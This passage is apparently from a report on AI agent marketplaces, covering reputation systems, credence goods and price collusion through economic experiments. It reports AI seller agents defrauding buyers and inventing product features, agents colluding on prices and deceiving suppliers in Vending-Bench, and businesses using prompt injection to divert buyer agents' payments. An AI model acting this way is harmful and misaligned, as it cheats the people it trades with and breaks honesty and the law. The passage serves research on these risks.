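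Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, argued that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They found a looser network of trusted associates with no clear membership, and traders who also used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents, much as European merchants did. In Abūn's case, they objected that his accusers had gone to court. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that the word they read as "court" means a hall where people gather. He also pointed to a merchant who appealed to a court several times against his Tunisian agent without success, but the agent suffered when his debtors withheld payment.

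The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Greif accepts that the Maghribis used courts, for example to register agreements and to make misconduct public, and Edwards and Ogilvie accept that informal sanctions helped. They disagree about how much courts and informal sanctions each contributed. The surviving papers may not be enough to settle this, because nobody deposited them systematically and most are letters rather than legal records.

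The more important fact for agent markets is that a Maghribi trader could not easily take on a new identity. His associates knew his family and his home town. Abūn signed one letter with the name of his birthplace in North Africa, which Greif reads as an attempt to stress that he belonged. The case is good evidence that reputation, with or without help from courts, can support long-distance trade when a new identity is almost impossible to get. It provides little evidence about markets where a new identity is nearly free.

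### Strangers on eBay

eBay is a closer comparison because its buyers and sellers are mostly strangers. Friedman and Resnick observed that in its early years, a seller with a bad record could register again under a new email address. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues tested what a good record was worth in *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006). An established dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his usual name.

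New sellers on eBay therefore earned modestly less than established ones, by about $8 on a $100 sale. If a seller took $100 and kept goods worth $90, the lower prices would cancel out the gain after about eleven sales under a new name. That could deter a dealer who sells every day, but not somebody who plans to sell only a few things.

In a second test by Resnick and colleagues, one or two negative ratings did not reduce what buyers would pay a new seller. But Friedman and Resnick cite two earlier studies that found lower prices after negative comments, at least for some kinds of goods, and no clear effect from positive comments.

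Seller ratings on eBay were inflated. Nosko and Tadelis found in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015) that the average seller had 99.3% positive feedback and the median seller 100%, so a seller with 97% could look excellent to a newcomer and still be among the worst on the site. Friedman and Resnick suggest this was partly because users hesitated to leave bad feedback in case the other side returned it.

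Sellers also behaved worse when they were about to leave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cabral and Hortaçsu's *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010) found a 44% rise in negative feedback before sellers left eBay. This fits the calculation, in which a seller without a next round has no future business to lose.

eBay grew into a huge market despite all this, so ratings don't have to work perfectly to be useful. But ratings can't take all the credit, since eBay also came to guarantee buyers' purchases.

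### The Lemon Market

The Lemon Market, one of two experiments in Agent Bazaar, tests what happens when AI agents trade and new identities are free. It is named after economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, in which good cars leave the market because buyers can't tell them from bad ones ("lemons"). Karten and colleagues had twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One fraudster controlled none, three, six or nine of the sellers. Its cars were worth $5,000 to a buyer, but it advertised them as much better, so a buyer who paid $30,000 for one lost $25,000.

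A buyer could see up to five offers in a round, each with a description, a price and the seller's rating. The rating was the share of positive votes among the last ten, and only buyers who had bought a car could vote. When the rating of one of the fraudster's identities fell below 0.3, a new identity rated 0.8 replaced it. In the earlier calculation's terms, *F* was zero and newcomers paid hardly any dues.

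The fraudster took less than 5% of revenue with three fraudulent sellers and, depending on which model the buyers used, between 10% and 17% with nine. Bids fell from about ten a round with three to about six with nine.

Fraudulent sellers took at most a sixth of the money, even though they made up three quarters of all sellers and new identities were free. That gives some grounds for optimism, but the market also lost about 40% of its bids, which hurt honest sellers as well as buyers. This resembles the problem Akerlof described, in which distrust prevents trades that would have benefited both sides.

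Some of that fall would have happened even without distrust. When only three of the twelve sellers were honest, about one buyer in six would have seen no honest offer, assuming each seller had one offer and each buyer saw five at random. That would explain a loss of one or two bids a round, but not four.

Both readings are tentative because Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times, with different random seeds, so the gap between 10% and 17% may partly be chance. They also report results only for markets where buyers could see ratings. Those buyers could also compare prices with descriptions and remember their own recent purchases, so it is unclear how much the ratings helped.

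The fraudster in the experiment sold bad cars whatever happened, so the results show how well buyers avoided a cheat, not whether losing business would have made it honest. The fraudster also could not write its own reviews, because only real buyers could vote. Karten and colleagues cite research on Amazon in which fake reviews misled buyers and reduced their trust in ratings generally.

Honest sellers' ratings stayed close to a perfect score, while the fraudster's identities averaged 0.4 to 0.5. But ordinary buyer agents did not use this difference systematically. When Karten and colleagues instructed buyers to check prices, descriptions and ratings against one another, the fraudster's share of revenue fell by roughly 30% in the market with six fraudulent sellers, and trade stayed at a similar level. This suggests that better buyers can recover some of the loss without new rules for sellers.

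### Sellers that plan to leave

In a May 2026 study, Lei and colleagues let seller agents choose whether to cheat. Ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds, all running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, so an honest sale earned $4. A poor product cost $2 to make, so a seller who passed it off as good earned $6. Buyers learned the quality after the purchase and left a public thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

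Before the agents acted, Lei and colleagues asked them about their plans. In markets with ratings alone, every seller showed an intention to exploit the end of trading, when a bad rating would no longer matter, and about 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. Their instructions set profit as their only goal but did not tell them to look for such weaknesses. The sellers sold far fewer fakes than these answers suggest, on average 46 of 357 sales, or about 13%.

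The 13% is better read as how much GPT-4o cheated when ratings had no consequences than as the failure rate of a reputation system. The buyers in this market had enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did, whatever the seller's rating, so cheating lost the seller no future business. Lei and colleagues recognise that a seller that cared only about profit would have cheated on every item from the first round. The result is therefore evidence of some honesty that the incentives don't explain, but it doesn't show how well ratings work when buyers act on them.

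Lei and colleagues then added a voluntary deposit. A seller could put up $8 to back a claim of good quality, and a buyer could challenge the claim for $1. If the claim was false, the seller lost the deposit, which turned the $6 profit into a $2 loss. Fakes fell to 14 of 462 sales, about 3%, and both sellers and buyers were better off. The difference was large compared with the variation across five runs of each market.

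Unlike a seller with only its reputation at stake, a seller that forfeits a deposit loses money in the same round, so neither its patience nor the price of a new name matters. Lei and colleagues calculate that a fake earns less than an honest sale once buyers challenge more than one false claim in four. Someone has to hold the deposits and check the goods, so Friedman and Resnick thought entry fees would be easier to run on an internet that distrusted central authorities. Deposits also made no clear difference when Lei and colleagues told sellers that they were in a price war. There were about eight fakes per run with deposits and ten without.

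### When a lost rating teaches nothing

The repeat-dealing argument also assumes that a seller connects lost sales with its own cheating. A firm's owner usually would, but an AI agent may not. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (July 2026) tested this with agents that wrote product listings based on real brand catalogues. The agents saw rival listings and some of a product's true features, and they could invent other features. Even when instructed to be honest, agents under pressure to compete added false features in 63% to 80% of listings.

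The platform in this experiment could not check the features. It saw only complaints, some from customers who complained by mistake. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a seller's rating by

*c* × (1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

where *D* is the rate of complaints, *r* is the seller's current rating from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. The tolerance τ, about 7.5%, protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. The term with λ makes the same excess of complaints cost a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much as a seller with a rating of zero. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully, so that each complaint against one stands for more lies. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but only 91% under a strong flat penalty without a tolerance.

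The penalty reduced dishonest sellers' sales, but on its own it hardly changed what they wrote. Their behaviour changed when they received a short note after each loss of rating, with instructions to watch their rating and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. The note did not mention honesty. When the agents kept this lesson in memory, the rate of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Without the memory, agents went back to inventing features once their ratings had recovered. A general note with the same timing had no effect, so the interruption was not the cause.

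Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents became honest out of self-interest, but a narrower finding is more useful here, which is that the agents did not learn from lost business unless something prompted them to. In a real market, the prompt might come from the principal, who sees the sales figures and can change the agent's instructions, but the experiment had no principals. It also lasted only six rounds, used models released by 2025, and gave sellers no way to return under a new name. The penalty for cheating would be much weaker if sellers could escape a bad rating by registering again.

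### What to look for in a particular market

The cost of a new identity should be compared with the most a seller could gain by cheating before buyers find out, which may be much more than the profit on an ordinary sale. A hotel with a registered company, a bank account and a building can't easily replace its identity, even if an AI agent handles its bookings. A seller known only by a blockchain address can get a new one for almost nothing. Limits on newcomers add to the cost of starting again, so a market that restricts new sellers to small bookings is safer than one that gives them a starting reputation score of 0.8 out of 1. If a bad record follows only the agent and not its principal, the principal can delete the agent and start another.

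A seller's record deters cheating only if the next buyer can see it and acts on it. Suppose, in the holiday flats example, that half of the seller's customers use a platform that doesn't show its record. A seller that cheats then keeps half its business, so honesty requires a δ of about 0.89 instead of 0.8. Buyers' agents may also ignore a record they can see, as they did in Lei and colleagues' market. A simple way to test for this is to check whether sellers with poor ratings sell less.

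The chance that a seller stays for another round sets an upper limit on δ. If more than one seller in five leaves after each round, δ is below 0.8 even for sellers who are otherwise perfectly patient, and in the example they will cheat. Complaints that cluster shortly before sellers disappear are a sign of this problem. Someone who lets a spare flat for a single festival weekend has no future business to lose, so guests are safer paying after they see the flat than relying on a rating.

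## Can buyers judge what they are offered?

Letting guests pay after they see the flat protects them only if they can tell a good flat from a bad one. Competition has the same limit, because it rewards sellers for what buyers notice. A seller who spends money on quality that buyers don't notice just has higher costs than its rivals.

### Why good sellers withdraw

In Akerlof's account of used cars, hidden quality can ruin a market even if nobody lies. Suppose holiday flats come in three qualities, in equal numbers, worth $100, $200 and $300 a night to a guest. Their owners won't accept less than $80, $160 and $240. If guests could see the quality, they would rent every flat, and each set of three flats, one of each quality, would create a total gain of $120 a night.

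Guests who can't see a flat's quality will pay at most the average value, $200. The owners of the best flats need $240, so they withdraw. The remaining flats are worth $150 on average, but the owners of the mid-quality ones need $160, so they withdraw too. Only the worst flats are left, and $100 of the $120 gain is lost.

Hidden quality doesn't always do this much damage. If owners would accept half of what their flats are worth to guests, a price of $200 would keep every owner in the market, although guests in the worst flats would pay twice what those flats were worth to them. Hidden quality does the most damage when sellers of good products have better uses for them than selling.

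Akerlof also described remedies that traders supply themselves, including guarantees, brand names and chains. A traveller in a strange town can choose a hotel chain she already knows. AI agents may help as well, since they can read every review and ask every seller the same questions. But some of the goods that agents trade will be hard to check. *LLM eBay* (2026) describes a market in fine-tuned models, which are AI models trained further for a particular style. The seller knows how well the training went, but the buyer cannot easily find out, and sellers can improve the measured match without improving the model.

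### When the buyer never finds out

The buyer of a credence good can't judge its quality even afterwards, whereas a hotel guest knows by morning whether the room was noisy. Suppose a heating engineer tells a hotel manager that her broken boiler needs a new pump for $600, when a $50 valve would have fixed it. The heating works once the pump is fitted, so she will probably never learn that she overpaid, and she may leave a five-star review. Reputation fails here even if sellers can't change their names, because the customers they overcharge are satisfied.

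Sellers of credence goods can cheat in three ways. Under-treatment is a repair too small to fix the problem. Over-treatment is a bigger repair than the problem needs. Overcharging is doing the small repair and billing for the big one. Only under-treatment shows up in the result. The same is true of medical, legal and financial advice.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests AI agents in a standard laboratory version of this problem. Four experts compete for four customers, and all eight are copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. Each customer has a big or a small problem with equal probability and doesn't know which. The customer gets 10 if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't, but pays either way. A customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

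Experts always diagnose the problem correctly. A major repair costs the expert 6 and solves large and small problems, while a minor repair costs 2 and solves only small ones. Experts post a whole-number price for each repair before customers choose whom to visit. A customer who visits an expert has to accept the diagnosis.

### What selfish traders should do

Without any rules, a selfish expert always does the minor repair and bills for the major one. A customer who foresees this expects a solution half the time, so visiting an expert who charges *p* for a major repair is worth

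½ × 10 − *p* = 5 − *p*.

This beats staying out only if *p* is at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers. Competition also pushes the price down to 3, the lowest at which an expert makes a profit. Each customer then gains 2 on average and each expert gains 1, so total income is 4 × (2 + 1) = 12.

Under liability, the expert must solve the problem, so a customer now gets 10 for certain. An honest repair costs the expert 4 on average. Experts still bill for the major repair every time, but competition brings that price down to 5. Each customer gains 5 and each expert gains 1, for a total of 4 × (5 + 1) = 24. The extra 12 comes from solving the big problems, since a major repair creates 10 in value at a cost of 6.

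The same theory predicts that a weaker rule, verifiability, would produce the same total of 24. Customers can see which repair they got, so the expert must charge the matching price. Experts who charge 3 for a minor repair and 7 for a major one make a profit of 1 on either, so they have no reason to choose the wrong one. In theory, customers will look for equal margins, and competition will force every expert to offer them.

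### What the agents did

Erlei and Meub either gave the experts no stated aim or gave them one of three: their own payoff, fairness between themselves and the customer, or the highest joint payoff. They ran 50 one-off markets for each combination of aim and rule.

Without rules, customers bought only from experts who aimed to maximise the joint payoff, and those experts charged so little that they lost money. The other experts asked 7 or 8 for a major repair and got no customers. Customers were right to avoid the experts with a selfish aim or no aim, who always planned to under-treat big problems and overcharge for small ones. But they also avoided the fair-minded experts, who would mostly have treated them honestly.

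Verifiability restored trade with experts who had no stated aim, but not with selfish or fair-minded ones. The selfish experts posted prices with equal margins, averaging 5 for a minor repair and 9 for a major one. In theory, equal margins signal honesty, but customers stayed away, and the experts intended to cheat anyway. Liability was the only rule that brought every customer into the market whatever the experts' aim. But under liability, experts with a selfish aim or no stated aim charged about 8 instead of the predicted 5, so customers gained about 2 each.

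The agents then played 16 rounds without liability, in 15 markets per setting. Almost nobody bought from selfish experts at their opening prices, but within a few rounds prices had fallen and most customers were buying. The selfish experts still under-treated nearly every big problem, and customers kept coming back as long as the price was low. When these customers could recognise individual experts, they earned 55 as a group over the 16 rounds, compared with the 102 they would have earned by staying out of the market.

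Under-treatment was the only kind of cheating these customers could detect, because they saw their own payoffs. They therefore erred in strategy, not through technical ignorance, by looking at prices and ignoring what the expert stood to gain from each repair. They had no symptoms to interpret, so the game doesn't show how much an agent that knows about boilers could help a buyer.

The experiment also limited "reputation" to each customer's private memory of each expert. A public record might work better, because an expert would risk losing all four customers instead of one.

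### People in the same market

The game's rules come from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), an experiment with human players by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. The table compares the human players' results with the agents', as Erlei and Meub report them. Trade is the share of customers who bought, and under-treatment is the share of big problems that got only a minor repair.

| Market | Trade: people | Trade: agents with no stated aim | Trade: selfish agents | Under-treatment: people | Under-treatment: agents with no stated aim | Under-treatment: selfish agents |
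|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 73% | 77% | 67% | 73% | over 99% | 100% |
| Reputation | 85% | 88% | 78% | 64% | 87% | 100% |
| Verifiability | 88% | 99% | 89% | 53% | 100% | 97% |
| Both | 93% | over 99% | over 99% | 36% | 99% | 100% |

Reputation and verifiability together halved under-treatment among people but hardly changed it among AI agents. But with verifiability alone, people still provided the wrong repair for more than half of the big problems, and Dulleck and colleagues concluded that liability was crucial while verifiability had at most a minor effect.

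Some of these results favour self-correction. Agents traded more often than people in most of the markets. They also paid less, with an average price between 2.7 and 4.7 when experts were selfish or had no stated aim, compared with more than 5 among people. Competition therefore made bad service cheaper for customers without giving them good service.

Under verifiability, fair-minded experts also earned more than selfish ones, which suggests that honesty can be profitable. But all four experts in a market had the same aim, so fair-minded experts never competed with selfish ones. The game also didn't allow second opinions, which agents could otherwise collect easily.

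The income figures are less reliable than the rates of cheating. With selfish experts and no verifiability, total income averaged 15.2 a round when customers could not recognise experts and 9.8 when they could. Under-treatment was universal in both markets, and such a market can yield only 12 a round on average. The incomes imply that about 69% of the customers served had small problems in the first market and 47% in the second. Most of the difference in income therefore seems to come from which problems customers happened to have, rather than from reputation.

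Buyers struggle to judge restaurant hygiene, since a diner who falls ill often doesn't know which meal caused it. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

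The last finding is in doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the cards arrived. Admissions then fell in neighbouring counties too, although their grading had not changed.

The cards are still good evidence that people respond to a simple signal of quality. A letter grade in a window is much easier to use than a comparison of an expert's profit margins, which may be part of why GPT-5.1's customers got so little from verifiability. But the cards only work if somebody inspects the kitchens and diners trust the inspector.

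### Fake awards, best-seller claims and the first offer

Most purchases are simpler than a boiler repair, and agents can handle them well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets for Mexican food and for building contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers' agents had to find the lowest-priced business that offered everything the customer wanted. When a perfect search engine gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search engine, the leading commercial models still did better than a buyer who knew every menu and price but not which businesses had amenities such as parking.

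Bansal and colleagues also let businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed awards they had never won, invented customer reviews or warned of food poisoning at their rivals. Others used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the buyer's agent in the text it reads. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although a strong injection worked on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and injections often diverted all their payments to the manipulator. This is moderately good news, because the newer and stronger models generally did better without any rule against lying.

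Subtler claims may be harder to resist. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed AI shoppers two matched products, added one sentence to one of them, and raised its price until the shopper chose it only half the time. At equal prices, shoppers chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for six kinds of wording, but the price increase needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, a pair of headphones with the added sentence could cost $121 and still be chosen half the time over a matched $100 pair.

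It can be reasonable to prefer a product because you believe 10,000 people bought it, but a seller can make that claim whether or not it is true. Most of the models that Buecheler and colleagues tested were also fairly old, including GPT-4o. Honest sellers may lose out because of their writing style alone. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) cites research by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants favoured product descriptions written by AI over those written by people, more strongly than human judges did.

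The agents' most striking weakness in Magentic Marketplace was a bias towards the first offer. They accepted the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues report that being first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was only 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%). Sonnet 4.5, the model hardest to deceive, took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

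Accepting the first offer does the customer no harm when all the offers are equal, but it does when a better one arrives later. A business can then gain more from a faster reply than from a better product. Bansal and colleagues suspect that accepting the first offer also helps explain why agents chose worse when they had more options. When the search engine returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to reason as little as possible, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

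It is unclear whether newer models share the bias, since nobody seems to have repeated the test on models from 2026 and published the results. The closest evidence is *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), which had 28 models choose between New York hotels. Five, all small open models, picked the hotel listed first in at least 88% of tasks, whatever it offered. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, however, weighed price and quality.

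But these models saw all the options at once. In Magentic Marketplace too, the stronger models largely ignored the order of search results, yet they still accepted the first proposal they received. Their problem seems to be a failure to wait for more proposals, which can occur even in models that choose well from a complete list. In bargaining, *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that final prices stayed close to the first figure named, even with the frontier models of the time.

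If the problem is that agents accept offers too early, it may be easy to fix. A principal could tell its agent to collect five offers before accepting one, or a platform could hold offers back until a deadline and show them together. Neither fix requires a regulator, but a platform that sells fast replies to businesses as a premium service might not want to hold offers back.

### Losing without noticing

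Even an agent that weighs every offer carefully may not choose what its principal would. In Kireyev's experiment, GPT-5.4 booked hotels that cost $247 a night on average, while the small model Phi-4 Mini, given the same tasks, booked hotels that cost $393. GPT-5.4 also favoured Wyndham hotels over independent ones, even after Kireyev controlled for price, quality and location. Someone who has used only one assistant would have no reason to suspect any of this.

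Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people can tell how well their agent did. For a week in December 2025, agents running on Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. Each employee explained what they wanted in an interview of less than ten minutes, after which nobody could intervene. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants were mostly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

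Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, including the real one, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Opus or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In these mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals. Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less; the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

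Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a gap that chance could easily produce.

The evidence that people did not notice is weaker than the headline finding suggests. More people preferred the Opus results, and a sample of 28 would usually be too small to detect a modest preference. The losses were also small, at two or three dollars an item. Goods changed hands only in an all-Opus run, so nobody received what Haiku had bought for them.

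Baronchelli explains the result by saying that people saw the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That explanation fits ordinary users better than it fits these participants, who saw the outcomes of all four runs before ranking them and still showed no clear preference. Most users lack that comparison and would probably notice less.

Buyers may also stop looking for alternatives. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) warns that recommendations that seem good can reduce people's desire to explore, and that exploring would otherwise correct some of the market's errors. Blatant mistakes are easier to notice, such as when one participant's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned.

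This weakens the argument that bad assistants will lose their users, at least when the harm is a price that looks ordinary but is a few dollars too high. But a bad assistant may still lose users who can't spot the overcharge themselves if someone else compares assistants and publishes the results. Kireyev released the hotel tasks so that anyone can test a new model on them. Consumer magazines have long published similar comparisons of washing machines. This works only if readers act on the results, but it doesn't require a rule for the whole market.

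### Signs that buyers cannot judge quality

The clearest warning sign is a seller that diagnoses the problem, sells the solution, and earns more from some diagnoses than others. A buyer can test such sellers by asking several to diagnose the same fault. If one recommends a valve and another a pump, at least one is wrong or dishonest. Agreement is less reassuring if the sellers' agents all run on the same model, because they may make the same error.

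Ratings are worth checking against independent inspections. If inspectors find many faults in a sample of repairs while the sellers average 4.9 stars, the stars mostly measure politeness and speed. It is also a bad sign if sellers with higher costs keep leaving while prices and complaints stay flat. Those sellers may be inefficient, but they may also offer better quality that buyers can't recognize and so won't pay extra for, as in Akerlof's model. A guarantee that costs the seller money when the product fails gives buyers some reassurance, but only about faults they can eventually detect.

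The buyers' agents need testing too. A tester can reorder the offers, delay the best one by a minute, or delete "best-selling" from a listing. If the agent's choice changes with the order or the delay, it isn't judging quality, and if it changes with the wording, the agent is relying on a claim that somebody needs to verify. A principal can also occasionally give the same errand to a second agent and compare the bills.

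## Does competition produce fair and stable prices?

Even a buyer who can judge every offer overpays if all the sellers charge too much. Competition normally prevents this, because a seller that cuts its price takes customers from the others. This protection disappears if sellers stop undercutting one another. It can also disappear if they undercut without limit, because most then go bankrupt and the survivors can charge what they like. AI agents have shown both behaviors in experiments.

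### How rivals can stop competing without talking

Tacit collusion keeps prices high without any agreement between sellers. Suppose two firms rent out identical holiday flats in one town. Each morning, each firm decides how many flats to offer. The nightly price that fills them all is $100 minus $1 for every flat the two firms offer. Each flat costs $10 a night to run.

If each firm does the best it can against the other, each offers 30 flats. The price is then $40, and each firm earns 30 × (40 − 10) = $900. If they offer only 45 flats between them, the price rises to $55 and each earns $1,012.50. But either firm could then maximize its own profit for the day by raising its supply from an average of 22.5 flats to 33.75. It would earn about $1,139 that day, while the other firm's profit would drop to about $759.

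Suppose the other firm notices, and both compete from the next day on. Using the continuation weight δ from the reputation calculation, holding back pays if

1,012.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,139 + 900δ/(1 − δ),

which requires a δ of at least about 0.53.

The patience that keeps a seller honest can therefore also keep its prices high. Speed helps collusion more than honesty, because prices are usually public and a rival's agent can see and respond to a price cut within seconds, while news of a fraud may take days to reach other buyers however fast agents trade. A firm with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 per year has a δ of about 0.9997 per day. More rivals make collusion harder, but not by enough to offset the effect of speed. In the same market, five firms need a δ of about 0.64 to sustain collusion, and ten need about 0.75.

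Patience alone is not enough for firms to collude. They also have to settle on the same high price without discussing it, and they have to tell whether a drop in sales comes from a rival's price cut or from weak demand. The calculation shows only that collusion can last once it has begun.

### From learning algorithms to language models

Jun Yeong Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) traces the modern laboratory evidence to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries out prices, keeps a running estimate of the profit from each, and gradually favours the most profitable. Two such programs came to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting too, and then both returned to the high price. The calculation relies on this pattern,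 which nobody had programmed.

Critics dispute whether the programs had learned to collude. Lee cites two studies in which prices looked collusive only because the programs had not experimented enough to find something better. In other research, the outcome depended on the program's design, particularly on whether it also learned from what it would have earned at other prices. A firm's choice of software might therefore matter more than any general tendency of algorithms to collude.

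Language models don't need thousands of rounds of trial and error to learn about price wars, because their training already covers them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents running on GPT-4, a model from 2023, in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Lee reports that the agents were told to maximise long-run profit and had no way to communicate. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and their written plans showed concern about avoiding price wars. But small, seemingly harmless changes to the instructions affected how much they colluded.

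That sensitivity is a fair objection to any claim that language models always collude. But it is less reassuring about markets, because a firm that tries several sets of instructions and keeps the most profitable may end up with a collusive one, without knowing why it works or intending anything illegal.

### German petrol stations

Another objection is that these laboratory markets are much simpler than real ones. The best answer comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how stations set prices as a sign of adoption. Most of these changes came at about the time the software spread. A station might adopt software because its local market was already changing, so they used adoption by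 the brand's headquarters to separate the software's effect from local conditions.

Assad and colleagues found that margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had just predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets with two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted the software. A 2020 draft of the study gives a preliminary figure of 28% for this rise.

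This is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition in an ordinary market, but it doesn't show how. The programs may have learned to avoid price cuts, or their makers may have designed them to. Competition may also weaken even if only some sellers adopt the software. Lee cites research by Brown and MacKay in which some sellers' faster pricing technology raised prices at all sellers. One explanation is that a slower seller gains little from a price cut that a faster rival will match at once.

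The petrol stations' 2017 pricing software was also not a language model, so this evidence supports the general worry about automated pricing more than any prediction about today's agents.

### Four sellers and four models

Lee's own experiment addresses two further objections, that most tests had only two sellers and that all the sellers ran the same program. Four firms each sold a slightly different product for 200 rounds. They could see one another's past prices but could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention coordination. The firms ran on the cheapest current versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Lee tested eleven combinations of models 20 times each.

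A unit cost $1.00 to supply. The competitive price was $1.33, and the price that would maximise the firms' joint profit was $2.05. When all four firms ran on Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion. Four Gemini firms captured 72%, and four DeepSeek firms 24%. Four GPT firms' prices never settled and averaged $2.62, which was so high that many customers bought nothing and the firms earned less than they would have from competing.

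Using a variety of models may help keep prices competitive, but it isn't reliable protection against collusion. Mixed markets captured 31% of the extra profit on average, against 40% in markets with a single model, a difference that chance could easily produce. *Institutional AI* likewise found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs. In Lee's experiment, markets with one firm on each model came closest to competition, at 2%, while markets with two Gemini and two Claude firms reached 92%. Lee treats the 2% result as a significant effect of mixing, but no effect of a particular mixture remains statistically significant after correction for the seven mixtures tested.

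Much of this pricing does not fit the theory of tacit collusion well. In that theory, firms keep prices high because they expect punishment for cutting them. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut them, Claude and Gemini firms lowered their own prices only about one time in five. DeepSeek firms took advantage by charging slightly less, and earned the most in mixed markets. Gemini firms opened at the highest price and earned less than Claude or DeepSeek firms.

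This leaves some room for self-correction, since a newcomer could undercut such sellers without starting a price war. But sellers who only need to be a few cents cheaper have no reason to cut prices by more than that.

Owners would probably correct only some of these errors. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every firm stayed at its opening price of $3.00 and earned less than half of the competitive profit. An owner who looked at those accounts would have a strong reason to change the agent's instructions, but one whose agent held the price at $2.05 would see excellent results and leave the instructions as they were.

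### When agents can email each other

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, runs a benchmark called Vending-Bench Arena, in which each AI agent manages a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. The agents can email one another, so the benchmark tests both open and tacit price-fixing. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices in the benchmark.

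Results since then have changed with almost every model. In five games that Andon Labs described in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted them. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in ten.

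Later in the summer, all the competitors in one test began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Human cartels are also prone to this kind of cheating, which is one reason to expect competition to break up cartels.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either, although all three new models deceived their suppliers. Capable agents therefore don't inevitably form cartels, but a finding about one version may not hold for the next, and buyers at a vending machine don't choose which model sets the prices.

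Knowing the law does not reliably stop an agent from breaking it. In one game, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later pursued it, calling it "market stabilization". It may have behaved worse because it knew nobody would be hurt. Still, in *Institutional AI*, a written ban did not reduce collusion, but enforced sanctions did.

### When prices fall too far

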